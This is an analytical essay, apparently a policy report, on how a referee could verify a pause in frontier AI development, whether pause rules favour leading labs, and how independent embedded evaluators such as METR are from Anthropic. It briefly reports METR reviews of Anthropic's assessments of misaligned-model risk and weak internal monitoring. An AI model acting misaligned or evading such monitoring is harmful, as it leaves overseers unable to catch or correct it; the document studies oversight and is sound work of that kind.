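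A secret AI project now needs chips and rare experts. Once AI systems can do the research, it will need only chips and a capable enough model, and fewer people will know about it. Anthropic reports that Claude writes most of the company's code, which suggests that this change is well under way. But automation helps a referee in one way, because reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading everything an employee writes.

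Scher lists 28 possible checks. He favours whistleblowers and intelligence work for finding secret projects, and automated review of code and AI activity for labs that have declared themselves. He would also have inspectors examine training on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, which could catch a secret discovery when a lab tries to use it at scale. He considers unknown data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easily countries could verify a ban on research. Scher works at MIRI and would like such a ban to succeed, so his doubts deserve some weight.

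### One cluster, one claim

Suppose lab A declares that a cluster of 10,000 chips serves only models that existed before the pause. Amodo lists a similar claim among those it wants to make provable. Lab A's rival, lab B, could ask for seven kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it would help to show | Does B have to trust the inspector? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and chip sales records | The site exists and is about the declared size | No, B can check this itself |
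| A count of the chips on site | Nobody has added or removed chips | Yes |
| Power readings compared with a baseline | The chips are serving and not training | Partly: B can analyse the readings, but the inspector vouches for the baseline |
| Fingerprints of network traffic | A has not rewritten its records | Partly: B can keep a copy, but the inspector vouches that the taps cover every cable |
| Re-running a random sample of the work | The declared models produced the declared answers | Partly: B can help draw the sample and examine the software, but the inspector reports the result |
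| Interviews with the cluster's staff | They know of no other work | Yes |
| Tests of A's public models | Their abilities have not jumped | No, B can run the tests itself |

The two checks B can do alone are the least informative. They show that the cluster exists and that A's public products haven't improved, but not what the chips are doing or whether A has a better model in-house. B could depend less on the inspector by helping to vet the sensors and taps. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, open designs that are the same for everyone and having both sides take apart a random sample of the devices. B would still need to trust that the inspector had installed the rest properly.

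How much B can learn from a random sample depends on how many chips A uses to cheat and how many fingerprints the referee checks. If the fingerprints cover all 10,000 chips evenly, and A can't produce matching work for a fraction f of the fingerprints because those chips were doing something else, then n random checks have a 1 − (1 − f)^n chance of finding at least one mismatch. If A cheats with 100 chips, f is 1%, and 300 checks will find a mismatch 95% of the time. If A cheats with only ten, f is 0.1%, and the same 300 checks will find one just 26% of the time. The referee would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. In Scher's example, even eight chips were enough for about half of the new methods.

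Checking more samples also produces more false alarms, because AI models don't always give the same output when they repeat a job. If honest work failed to match once in a thousand times, 3,000 checks would have a 95% chance of turning up at least one innocent mismatch. The referee couldn't treat a single mismatch as proof of cheating. It would need to investigate further before ruling, and A would have to open more of its records.

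### Is the cheating that matters large or small?

The AI Frontiers article compares hiding a training run from inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. This seems right for a large run at a lab that has let inspectors in. The run would need thousands of chips, a lot of power and the silence of many employees, and would leave traces in logs the lab already keeps. A pause that banned only training above a high limit could probably start with human inspectors and improve its technology later.

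Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful because the limit would have to keep falling. As training methods improve, a lab needs less compute to reach the same dangerous ability, and a violation fits into a smaller building. They think inspectors could still keep control of known chips and track new ones, but that finding hidden sites would become impractical. Even now, they can't rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Leading American labs might find it harder than a government to conceal one, since they would need suppliers, builders and electricity in a country where employees can talk to the press.

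With these labs, the referee's bigger problem is probably research. A lab could obey a ban on large training runs and spend the pause testing ideas on a few chips. If the pause also banned this research, the referee would be unlikely to catch it, and perhaps no realistic penalty would deter it. If the pause allowed the research, every lab would restart with a stock of ideas it hadn't yet tried at scale, and the resulting jump in ability could cancel some of the time the pause had gained. The referee could inspect the first large runs after the restart for methods developed during the pause, but it would have to work out when the lab came up with each method.

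## Why do rivals suspect the referee would favour a competitor?

A referee will often have to use judgement to decide when a lab came up with a method, or whether an alignment run counts as development. Each ruling could set one lab back by months while its competitors carry on. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that most people in the debate want some oversight of AI, but few trust the companies or the safety advocates who come from inside them. Amodei's November proposals for legislation fared little better than his September plan, meeting a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

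Critics often treat three separate complaints as one: that the rule is unfair, that the referee is biased, and that the proposer is insincere. Proving one doesn't prove the others. Suppose every lab has to stop for 90 days when its models reach a set level. If the referee lets lab A restart after 60 days but holds lab B for the full 90, the referee is biased even though the rule is fair. If the rule itself exempts A, B is at a disadvantage even when an honest referee enforces it. Neither case shows why anyone proposed the pause. A company that cares only about profit might propose a fair rule, and a company that sincerely fears AI might propose one that happens to favour itself.

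These problems also have different remedies. Labs can redraft an unfair rule, and replace a biased referee or appeal its rulings. An insincere proposer does little harm once a binding rule and a sound referee are in place. The proposer's motives matter more under a voluntary agreement, because a lab that never wanted to slow down will leave as soon as staying puts it at a disadvantage.

### Would a pause freeze the leader's advantage?

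Olson reports that David Sacks, who still chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both argued that a slowdown brokered by the leading labs could preserve their lead. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) lists other ways the leaders might benefit. They could earn back what they had spent on existing models, and a voluntary slowdown might delay stricter laws. Costly safety standards and limits on chip exports could also stop smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, from catching up. Amodei gave these critics some support when he promised in the September essay that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

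Whether a pause freezes the lead depends on the rule. Suppose lab A reaches ability level L on day 0, and lab B is three months behind. Both advance at the same steady speed while working, and neither progresses during a hold. Reaching a higher level, M, takes another three months of work.

| Rule | B reaches L | A reaches M | B reaches M | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 180 | |
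| 90-day hold on A alone | Day 90 | Day 180 | Day 180 | B, which draws level |
| 90-day hold for each lab when it reaches L | Day 90 | Day 180 | Day 270 | B for a while, then A regains its full lead |
| Both stop from day 0 to day 90 | Day 180 | Day 180 | Day 270 | A, whose best model goes unmatched for twice as long |
| Cap on compute at the amount A used to reach L | Day 90 if B lacks only chips, later if its methods are worse | When its methods improve | When its methods improve | The lab with the better methods |

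A hold on the leader alone wipes out A's lead, so A probably wouldn't agree to it. A would also have a reason to hide how capable its model is, so that another lab triggers the hold instead. In practice, B might not quite catch up in 90 days, because followers slow down as they get closer, as in Gan's model.

Applying the hold to each lab in turn looks more even-handed, but A soon regains its lead. On day 90 B's model is as good as A's, and customers could switch. B then has to stop just as A restarts, and by day 180 A is three months ahead again. If the rule instead takes effect on day 1 and exempts labs that have already passed L, the hold applies only to B. A reaches M on day 90 and B on day 270, so B's lag doubles to six months. Whoever chooses the level and the date can therefore decide the winner without naming any lab.

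A common calendar stop is the easiest of these rules to check, because the referee doesn't have to measure anyone's ability. It also best fits the charge Sacks and Gurley make. B reaches L on day 180 instead of day 90, so A can sell the best model for twice as long, and for the first half of that time it doesn't have to pay to train the next one.

Pacing could be worse for a follower than a pause. If both labs had to work at half speed, B would reach L on day 180, the same day A reached M. B would not reach M until day 360, so A's lead in time would double and stay doubled for as long as the limit lasted. If the limit applied only above L, B would still reach L on day 90 and stay 90 days behind.

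The effect of a compute cap depends on why B is behind. Suppose A needed 100 units of compute to reach L, and the cap allows 100 units for any one training run. If B's methods are just as good and it was only waiting for chips, it can finish its run on day 90 and catch up with A. If B gets only two-thirds as much out of each unit, it would need 150 units, which the cap forbids, so it stays behind until its methods are 50% more efficient. A cap therefore favours labs with good ideas over labs with many chips, although A may also use its stronger in-house models to find new ideas sooner.

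None of these rules is neutral, because each either takes away some of A's lead or denies B the chance to overtake A during the pause. The labs could define a neutral rule as one that leaves them where they would have been without it, but they disagree about where that is.

That disagreement also suggests the best reply to Sacks and Gurley. They compare a lead frozen by a pause with one that competition would erode. But if AI systems increasingly build their own successors, the lab with the best systems may pull further ahead. Suppose A's in-house models let it advance 20% faster than B. After a year without a pause, A's lead would have grown from three months of B's work to 5.4 months. A follower that expects the gap to widen should prefer a pause, while one that expects to overtake the leader should not.

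### Would the leaders write the rules?

Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, thinks Amodei has only asked for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic has already adopted. Such a rule would cost Anthropic little and its rivals more. Karpf objects to an industry shaping its own oversight, even if its leaders mean well.

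People with very different politics share this worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, has invested in Anthropic and praises its performance, but warned that the safety rules the company favours could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His criticism carries some weight because it goes against his stake in Anthropic, though such rules might hurt his other technology interests.

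Rivals worry partly because complying with safety rules doesn't cost smaller companies less. The technology blogger Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, observes that a $100 million training run is trivial for Anthropic but could bankrupt a start-up. If audits and reports cost every developer $10 million a year, they would take 10% of a $100 million budget but only 1% of a $1 billion one. Lawmakers can exempt companies below a certain size, but a growing lab would then face the cost at about the time it became a serious competitor.

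There is some direct evidence of what rules a leading lab proposes. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged it stronger in some ways than an existing proposal called the Frontier Act and weaker in others. He wasn't convinced that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that policymakers had asked to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. He said the pacing ideas were too new to include (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The draft lends support to Karpf's fear that a lab will settle for rules it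 finds comfortable, but it isn't much evidence about a pause, which it didn't cover.

The labs can fairly answer that they know more than anyone else about how frontier training works, so a rule written without them would probably be bad. Suggesting a rule also differs from deciding on it. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, proposes to separate the two by leaving standards and audits to independent bodies that neither the companies nor the White House control.

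Critics who agree that the labs shouldn't write the rules disagree about who should. Sacks wants no approval process at all. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he thinks the labs are already disciplined by market pressure and by product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he described the alarm about AI as "becoming a panic". Karpf wants more government enforcement, backed by the threat of heavy fines.

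Gurley dislikes regulation but thinks that a regulator, if there must be one, needs real power. In a post quoted in 东方财富网's *知名投资人警告：Anthropic CEO的AI监管设想存在缺陷* (2026) (roughly, "Well-known investor warns that Anthropic CEO's vision for AI oversight is flawed"), he wrote that investigators had traced the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Fukushima nuclear accident to regulatory capture. He concluded that the regulator must stand above the companies and answer for its decisions, and that a friendly third party with many ties to them cannot do the job.

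Gurley's examples don't quite support that conclusion. The American aviation regulator and the Japanese nuclear regulator were both government bodies with legal power over the companies they supervised, and by his own account the companies captured them anyway. The EconoTimes article instead uses Boeing to argue that self-regulation fails under competitive pressure, since the company hid the aircraft's limitations while trying to catch up with Airbus. If that is right, a lab that is behind could endanger a pause as much as the leading lab.

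### Would the rules shut out open-weight models?

Many businesses like open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because they are cheap and easy to adapt. In July 2026, 25 companies and groups published a letter urging Washington not to crack down on these models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM signed it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, notes that those three sell closed models and would gain most from a crackdown.

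Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted the letter in his first post on X. He and other technology leaders argued that restricting open models could weaken cybersecurity and concentrate power in a few closed providers (The Straits Times, *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models*, 2026). Sacks went further on a podcast that month, saying that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". He was objecting to attempts to label Chinese open models as stolen technology, and pointed out that two American start-ups, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026).

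A pause on large training runs needn't treat open models differently, because the referee would check the run before the developer decided whether to release the result. Meta seems to see no contradiction between supporting open models and slowing development, since it signed the open-weights letter and its chief scientist signed the employees' appeal for tools to pace the frontier. But if a safeguard rule required labs to show that they could monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model before passing a checkpoint, no open-weight developer could pass, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. That may be a good safety reason for the rule, but the rule would still leave the market above the checkpoint to closed labs.

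A pause might also affect companies that don't train models. Olson expects that China probably wouldn't join a voluntary slowdown, so an attempt to control AI could lead to restrictions on using Chinese models. Most of the best open models are Chinese, and American companies use them to save money and to depend less on the frontier labs. Olson thinks many of these businesses might revolt. A referee that enforced the restrictions would look to them like an agent of Anthropic and OpenAI, even if it acted honestly.

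The defenders of open models have interests of their own. Huang sold chips to nearly everyone in the industry, so he stood to gain from many model developers rather than a few powerful ones. A senior figure at a leading AI company made this point to the Financial Times after Huang left Nvidia in November, as quoted in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). That company presumably had something to gain from his departure.

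### Could inspectors leak trade secrets?

A lab that lets inspectors read its code and messages also has to worry about where they will work next. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf fears these evaluators would go easy on a future employer. But they could equally join a competitor and take what they had learned at the lab with them.

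This risk is greatest for the leader, because rivals can learn the most from its work. If an inspector later joined a rival and brought knowledge that saved it a month of work, a three-month lead over that rival would shrink to two. Under the same agreement, the leader could be right to fear leaks and the follower right to fear that the pause would preserve the leader's advantage, even if the referee were honest.

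A referee could reduce the danger by making inspectors wait before they join any AI company, and by paying them enough to accept the wait. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed in September to admit outside evaluators, so they evidently think some exposure is acceptable. But companies can more easily admit an evaluator they chose than one a competitor picked.

### Do the proposers mean it?

Much of the suspicion about motives comes from timing. When Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was about to file for a share offering that investors expected to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion, according to Olson. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that it didn't make him delay going public. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, in what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever. Trent treats the warnings as marketing, since a product powerful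 enough to end civilisation sounds valuable.

The timing is weak evidence of insincerity, because an honest chief executive might well have spoken in the same month. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, and Amodei says he became convinced over the summer that progress was speeding up. Asking to slow down also seems unlikely to help sell shares in a company whose price depends on growth. Olson reports that global markets dipped on the Monday after the essay appeared.

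What the labs have been willing to give up should be a better guide. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and had begun working with the evaluators by November. OpenAI twice stopped part of its frontier training. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is his own account, but Mowshowitz, who finds the company frustrating, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that requires a substantial sacrifice.

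Anthropic has also declined to make some sacrifices. In February 2026 it dropped its firm commitment to pause, which had been the best-known part of its safety policy. According to Trent, Anthropic said that less careful labs would take the lead if it slowed down alone. Trent reads this as an excuse to keep racing. But in the two-lab game even a sincere lab would refuse to stop alone, so we can't tell from the decision whether Anthropic is sincere.

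A better test would be whether a lab accepts a rule that leaves it worse off than its rivals. Anthropic gives up some privacy and staff time to host embedded evaluators, but they don't slow its training unless they find something. A hold on only the leading lab would set Anthropic back a great deal if it were ahead. Amodei's promise to preserve commercial advantage suggests he isn't offering to accept such a rule.

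Amodei may sincerely want Anthropic to keep its lead for the good of the world. He argues that Anthropic can push other companies towards safer practices more effectively when it leads, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Somebody who believes this may fight harder to keep the lead than somebody who only wants the money, so Amodei's sincerity is not much comfort to a rival.

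The technology investor Gavin Baker wrote that Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". The critics have interests too. Sacks advises a president who rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, and Gurley made his career backing start-ups that had to fight established companies. But Gurley already held this view three years before Amodei's essay, when Fortune (2023) described him getting a conference audience to shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" None of this shows whether the critics' argument about the frozen lead is right, since that depends on the rule and on how fast the leader would otherwise pull away.

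Baker did not want "a few humans in control of intelligence", and that objection would stand even if those few were honest. A rival could disregard Amodei's motives if it could accept the rule and if Anthropic could not choose, pay or dismiss the referee. But the evaluator Amodei named in his essay was METR, and the sceptics Olson cites think its financial and personal ties to Anthropic make it unacceptable to competitors.

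## Can evaluators invited in by the labs act as referee?

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do and studies the risk of losing control of them. In October 2026 Anthropic let a METR team into its offices as embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. Amodei had called this the "key step" towards being able to verify promises about pacing. METR published the first results on November 5, so there is now some evidence of how an invited evaluator and its host behave.

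### What METR may see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for inviting evaluators in. Anthropic can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can look at this material on the public's behalf and report their conclusions.

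EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the main terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use its internal tools about as freely as the company's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic says it has no veto. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

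This is a lot of access for an outsider, but a referee would also want to know what the risk assessment teams can't see. A lab that hid a training run from its rivals would probably hide it from its own risk assessors too, and METR would then miss it for the same reason. But having six outsiders in the building does give uneasy employees someone to talk to.

Anthropic invited METR voluntarily. It has also signed the White House Accord, which commits it to use outside auditors or evaluators but lets it choose them. The blogger SE Gyges argued a month before the terms came out that METR's staff would know they could "simply be kicked out" if they didn't cooperate. A contract could guarantee METR a minimum stay, but METR would have to sue Anthropic to enforce it. A rival relying on METR's reports would want somebody other than Anthropic to decide when METR leaves.

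### What METR has found at Anthropic

METR was criticising Anthropic's evidence well before it began working inside the company. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It then published its original review alongside a second version that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections.

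METR published its next review on October 20, five days after Anthropic announced the new access, but had started it under the old terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all of the review's conclusions.

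The November work drew on much deeper access. METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and reviewed what the company had said in August about the resulting risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

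Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk and say where they depended on hidden material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing their contents. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

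Anthropic cut nothing from the October review, when it had a veto, but cut a great deal in November, after giving up the veto. The most likely reason is that METR had seen far more in November and had more to leave out. An evaluator with deeper access can reach better conclusions, but it can publish a smaller share of the reasons for them. This is a problem for a referee because Anthropic wanted to keep the evidence from other AI developers, who most need convincing in a pause.

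Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that outsiders should only have to trust evaluators not to lie, without also having to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which of them are competent and which are too friendly to their hosts. She thought METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in came close to this standard, since a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. She also expected trade secrets to force some redactions. The November assessment fell well short of her standard, through no obvious fault of METR's.

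These reviews should only partly reassure a rival who suspects METR of being soft. Criticism is better evidence of fairness than a clean report. Suppose a fair evaluator publishes a damaging criticism in half of its reviews and a soft evaluator does so in a tenth. A rival who starts at even odds should then put the chance that METR is fair at 83% after reading one such criticism. But METR agreed in all three cases that the risk was low, and none of its criticisms required Anthropic to stop anything. A soft evaluator might well criticize Anthropic's reasoning and still accept its conclusion. A finding that delayed Anthropic by several months would be much more convincing.

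### How independent is METR?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its title question with a flat no. Its most serious charge is that METR's people are too close to Anthropic's. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

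The complaint about money has two parts. The first is that METR refuses cash from the labs but accepts free tokens, the units of text by which labs charge for the use of their models. The second is an indirect link to Anthropic through grants. Gyges says that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that Coefficient Giving had funded that programme. Coefficient, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

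METR's own records support some of this. Its home page says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided access and tokens. METR's *Updates* confirm that it began as part of the Alignment Research Center, left in 2023, and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

| Gyges's claim | What supports it | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
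| METR benefits from free tokens | METR confirms it | That they are worth millions of dollars, or affect its findings |
| METR's staff are close to lab staff | METR's own statement, which Gyges quotes | That friendship has softened a review |
| METR grew out of a centre that Open Philanthropy funded | METR confirms that it came from the centre; Gyges reports the funding | That this funding still matters |
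| Coefficient's money reached METR through RAND | Gyges reports both grants | That Coefficient intended this, which Gyges suspects but admits can't be proved |

Anthropic's competitors also supply METR with tokens, so the tokens are a weaker tie to Anthropic in particular. They may give METR a reason to stay on good terms with the labs in general, but that would worry the public more than OpenAI. The $10 million is also small compared with the $71 million, although a rival would care more about who provided the rest. The personal ties are harder to dismiss, because METR's own description of its social ties gives a rival grounds for suspicion, and suspicion alone can undo a pause. However, the ties don't show that METR has softened a finding, and the review in May suggests that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic.

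Anthropic's standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes fairly close to financial independence, since it takes no cash from Anthropic. It is less independent operationally because it works in Anthropic's offices, with Anthropic's equipment, for as long as Anthropic wants it there.

METR is also small. Gyges puts its staff at about 35, few of them directly evaluating models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. If METR placed six people at each of the five leading American labs, it would need 30 of the 35. It can afford to hire more, but most people who understand frontier training well enough to inspect it have worked in the same small circle. An evaluator that hired only people with no ties to the labs would have fewer conflicts of interest but would probably miss more.

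Sharing an evaluator with a competitor carries a further risk, because METR could end up holding several labs' secrets. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. In an August security update, METR (2026) reported that in March attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses for public models, and that in May somebody had probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

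### The evaluators' own rules

Several evaluators have tried to define independence themselves. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the nonprofit founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist for independent evaluations. Under AEF-1, the company that made the AI system must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor holds in the evaluator and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

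The AI Evaluator Forum went further in September 2026, after Amodei's essay had prompted debate about embedded evaluators. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks labs to use evaluators that they don't own or govern, that do no other significant business with them, and that accept no payment that depends on the findings. It also asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, and that labs admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree with each other and with the lab.

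The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman isn't persuaded. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the ties between AI companies, the charities that their investors fund, and the Forum's twelve members. He argues that staff move among all three, and that putting a nonprofit between an investor and an evaluator doesn't remove the investor's influence. He says his objection is about structure and appearances, so it still applies to a former lab employee who has sold their shares. He uses METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published every detail of a conflict.

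After that essay, people involved with the Forum referred Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), identifies five gaps in it, three of which matter a good deal for a pause.

The first concerns jobs. AEF-1's checklist covers people who work for a lab now, but not those who have just left or are about to join. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the checklist didn't show his recent employment. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. The more striking case is METR's November assessment of Anthropic, where one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job and the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR deserves credit for telling readers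 more than the checklist required. But Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope to be hired by their hosts still came true within weeks.

AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't bar that company's competitors from doing so. In November OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI company in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, as one of its embedded assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds but would let it do the work. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Critics of METR mostly worry that an evaluator will be too kind to its host. Under a pause, a lab like OpenAI would also have to consider whether an evaluator in which its main rival had a stake might treat it harshly or pass on what it saw.

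The third problem is that evaluators who want to be invited back have an incentive to stay on good terms with the lab, even if nobody mentions it. This is harder to fix with a better form, and AEF-1 can't remove the incentive while the lab controls access. Bak-Coleman also complains that the rules are too lax about relatives, friends and colleagues, and that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

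Bak-Coleman isn't neutral, since he has dismissed the idea that AI might destroy humanity as a crank claim. But the gaps would also matter to someone who took that danger seriously, perhaps more. AEF-1 relies heavily on disclosure, which works reasonably well for research because readers can discount a paper whose author has a conflict of interest. A lab can't discount an evaluator's ruling that has stopped its training, so some of the conflicts that AEF-1 only asks evaluators to disclose would have to disqualify a referee.

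### Does paying for an evaluator help?

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm with more than enough people. The companies announced the arrangement on September 18. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture's staff will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, and will also assess the models' alignment and test their safeguards.

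Accenture also appears to have more Claude Code users than any other Anthropic customer, judging by the size of its deployment. On the day the companies announced their deal, the Forum published its letter asking labs to avoid evaluators with whom they do other significant business. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition. Losing Anthropic's fees might not hurt Accenture much, since its yearly revenue is around $70 billion, but it would hurt the people who run its evaluation business.

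Anthropic will pay for the work directly. It says in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and that it is paying because neither source exists yet. This position is sensible, and by taking it Anthropic openly admits that the present arrangement is wrong.

A pool would make the evaluator's income depend less on any one lab's approval. Suppose five labs each paid $40 million a year into a fund, and the fund chose the evaluators. If Anthropic disliked a finding and withdrew, the fund would still have $160 million. If the evaluator instead had a direct $200 million contract with Anthropic, it would lose all of it. But a pool that the labs governed together could still favour evaluators they were all comfortable with. Smaller developers could reasonably object to that even if the five labs didn't. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15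 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors

Amodei said that embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. American bank supervisors do work this way, but they also have legal powers. They can demand records, and their agencies can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. The bank doesn't choose its supervisors and can't dismiss them. METR's evaluators also work on site and have access, but they have none of the supervisors' legal powers.

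Gyges calls the comparison "a malicious lie". That seems too strong, because Amodei was citing a precedent for placing outsiders inside a company and didn't claim that METR could punish anyone. But the comparison could easily reassure a rival more than it should.

Legal powers didn't keep all bank supervisors independent either. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked Columbia University finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described a culture in which supervisors deferred to banks and feared contradicting their superiors. One employee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

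Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed two years later and worked as an examiner inside Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that finding, and the Fed dismissed her after seven months when she refused. She had secretly recorded many hours of meetings, and ProPublica and *This American Life* released parts of the recordings in 2014. The Fed denied dismissing her over her findings. A court rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds without resolving the factual dispute.

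These cases suggest that working alongside a company can make inspectors too sympathetic to it even if it doesn't pay them, and METR starts with closer social ties than a newly hired examiner would have. But part of the trouble at the Fed was that the public rarely sees what bank examiners find, which makes a timid supervisor hard to spot. METR has the advantage of publishing its reviews, which let Gyges and Bak-Coleman criticize them in detail, though Anthropic's redactions reduce that advantage.

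Bak-Coleman points to nuclear power as another model for embedded evaluation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at power plants, and its rules require plants to give them access equivalent to a regular employee's, much as Amodei proposes for AI. But the NRC employs the inspectors, decides where they go, limits how long they stay at one plant, and can order a reactor to shut down. The industry covers much of the cost through fees to the agency, so no plant pays its own inspector. AI labs could copy the rotation and the funding fairly quickly, but the power to order a shutdown would have to come from a government.

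### Which of the five tasks could METR do?

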